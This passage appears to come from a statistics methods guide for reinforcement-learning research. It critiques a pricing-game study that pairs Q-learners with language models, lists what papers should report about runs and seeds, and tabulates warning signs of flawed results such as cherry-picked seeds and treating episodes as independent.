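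The prices aren't directly comparable either. For games that didn't converge, Keppo and colleagues averaged the lowest price in period 1,000, which is below the average of both sellers' prices whenever those prices differ. Recalculating every game's average price over its last 100 periods would put all conditions on the same scale and require no new games.

The ten games may also provide fewer than ten independent observations of the Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues describe pairing "the converged Q-learning agent" with a language model. If the same trained seller played in all ten games, the results provide little evidence of what another trained seller would do.

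To check their other results, Keppo and colleagues played five games per condition with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers again charged the most, 57% above the competitive price, and pairs with unequal patience or data charged less. But the pair with unequal patience still charged 36% above the competitive price, a larger markup than that of the patient pairs in the main study. The effects had the same direction as in the main study but different sizes. Keppo and colleagues say they are looking for robust directional patterns, not precise effects, which is the right way to read their numbers.

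### What to report

A study of outcome frequencies should give readers enough information to recount the outcomes themselves:

- the final score and outcome label of every run, with its seed, in a file that others can download
- the number of runs started, including any that crashed, diverged or ran out of time
- how the researchers chose the seeds, and whether they did so before seeing any results
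- the distribution of starting points, and which sources of randomness change with the seed
- the training length, and whether any runs continued beyond it
- the number of evaluation episodes per run, and whether agents explored during them
- the labelling rule, with the date when the researchers fixed it

The sentence reporting the main result for the old reward in the worked example might then be "Of 93 runs, 56 ended in cooperation (60%, 95% Wilson interval 50% to 70%), 29 ended in defection, six had not settled and two crashed."

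### Judging a published study

A reader can sometimes tell whether a reported standard error treats episodes from the same run as independent. Suppose a paper reports cooperation in 60% of episodes with a standard error of 2 points, from five runs of 100 episodes each. Treating all 500 episodes as independent gives $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/500}$, or 2.2 points, so the researchers probably made that assumption. If each population either always cooperates or never does, the correct figure is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/5}$, or about 22 points.

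Readers can also easily allow for missing runs. If a research group started 20 runs and reports that 12 of 16 cooperated, the published frequency is 75%, but the frequency among all 20 could be from 60% to 80%, depending on how the other four ended. Patterson and colleagues advise against dropping or replacing a run that diverged, because the failure may be a genuine result of the algorithm.

Selecting the best runs distorts the result more. If 30% of runs cooperate, someone who makes 30 runs and keeps the best five has a 97% chance of having five cooperative runs to report.

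Patterson and colleagues found a possible case of reporting only the best runs when they tried to reproduce a well-known comparison of SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah. When they followed only the paper, their 30 SAC runs scored lower than the five published runs. They then found that the published code could begin with 10,000 random actions, which the paper hadn't mentioned. Adding these actions brought their mean into line with the published results, but their runs still varied more. Keeping only the best five of their 30 seeds gave a closer match.

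This doesn't prove that the original researchers picked which seeds to report. The shaded bands in both sets of plots span the worst run to the best, and such a band tends to be wider with 30 runs than with five. Only a complete list of the original runs could settle the question.

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The mean lies where few or no runs do | Averaging over two different outcomes | Plot one point per run and count each group |
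| Very narrow error bars from few runs and many episodes | Treating episodes as independent runs | Average each run first, then recalculate the error bar |
| A shaded band narrower than the wobble in the mean curve | An invalid interval, or one that isn't what readers assume | Find out what the band shows and recalculate it from the separate runs |
| "Top five seeds", or no account of how the researchers chose them | Selection of the best runs | Ask for every seed tried, or repeat the study with new seeds |
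| Different numbers of runs across conditions, or gaps in the seed list | Dropped or replaced failures | Compare runs started with runs reported, and test the worst case |
| Scores from each run's best checkpoint | Counting temporary cooperation as lasting | Relabel every run at the last checkpoint |
| Learning curves still moving at the end | Training stopped too early | Extend a random sample of runs |
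| A threshold with no stated reason | A labelling rule chosen to suit the result | Recount the outcomes at several thresholds |
| "Always" or "never" after five or ten runs | Mistaking an unseen outcome for an impossible one | Calculate the upper limit on its frequency |
| "No difference" after a non-significant test | Too few runs to detect one | Calculate the interval for the difference |
| Different measures for converged and unconverged runs | Comparing unlike quantities | Apply one measure to every run |
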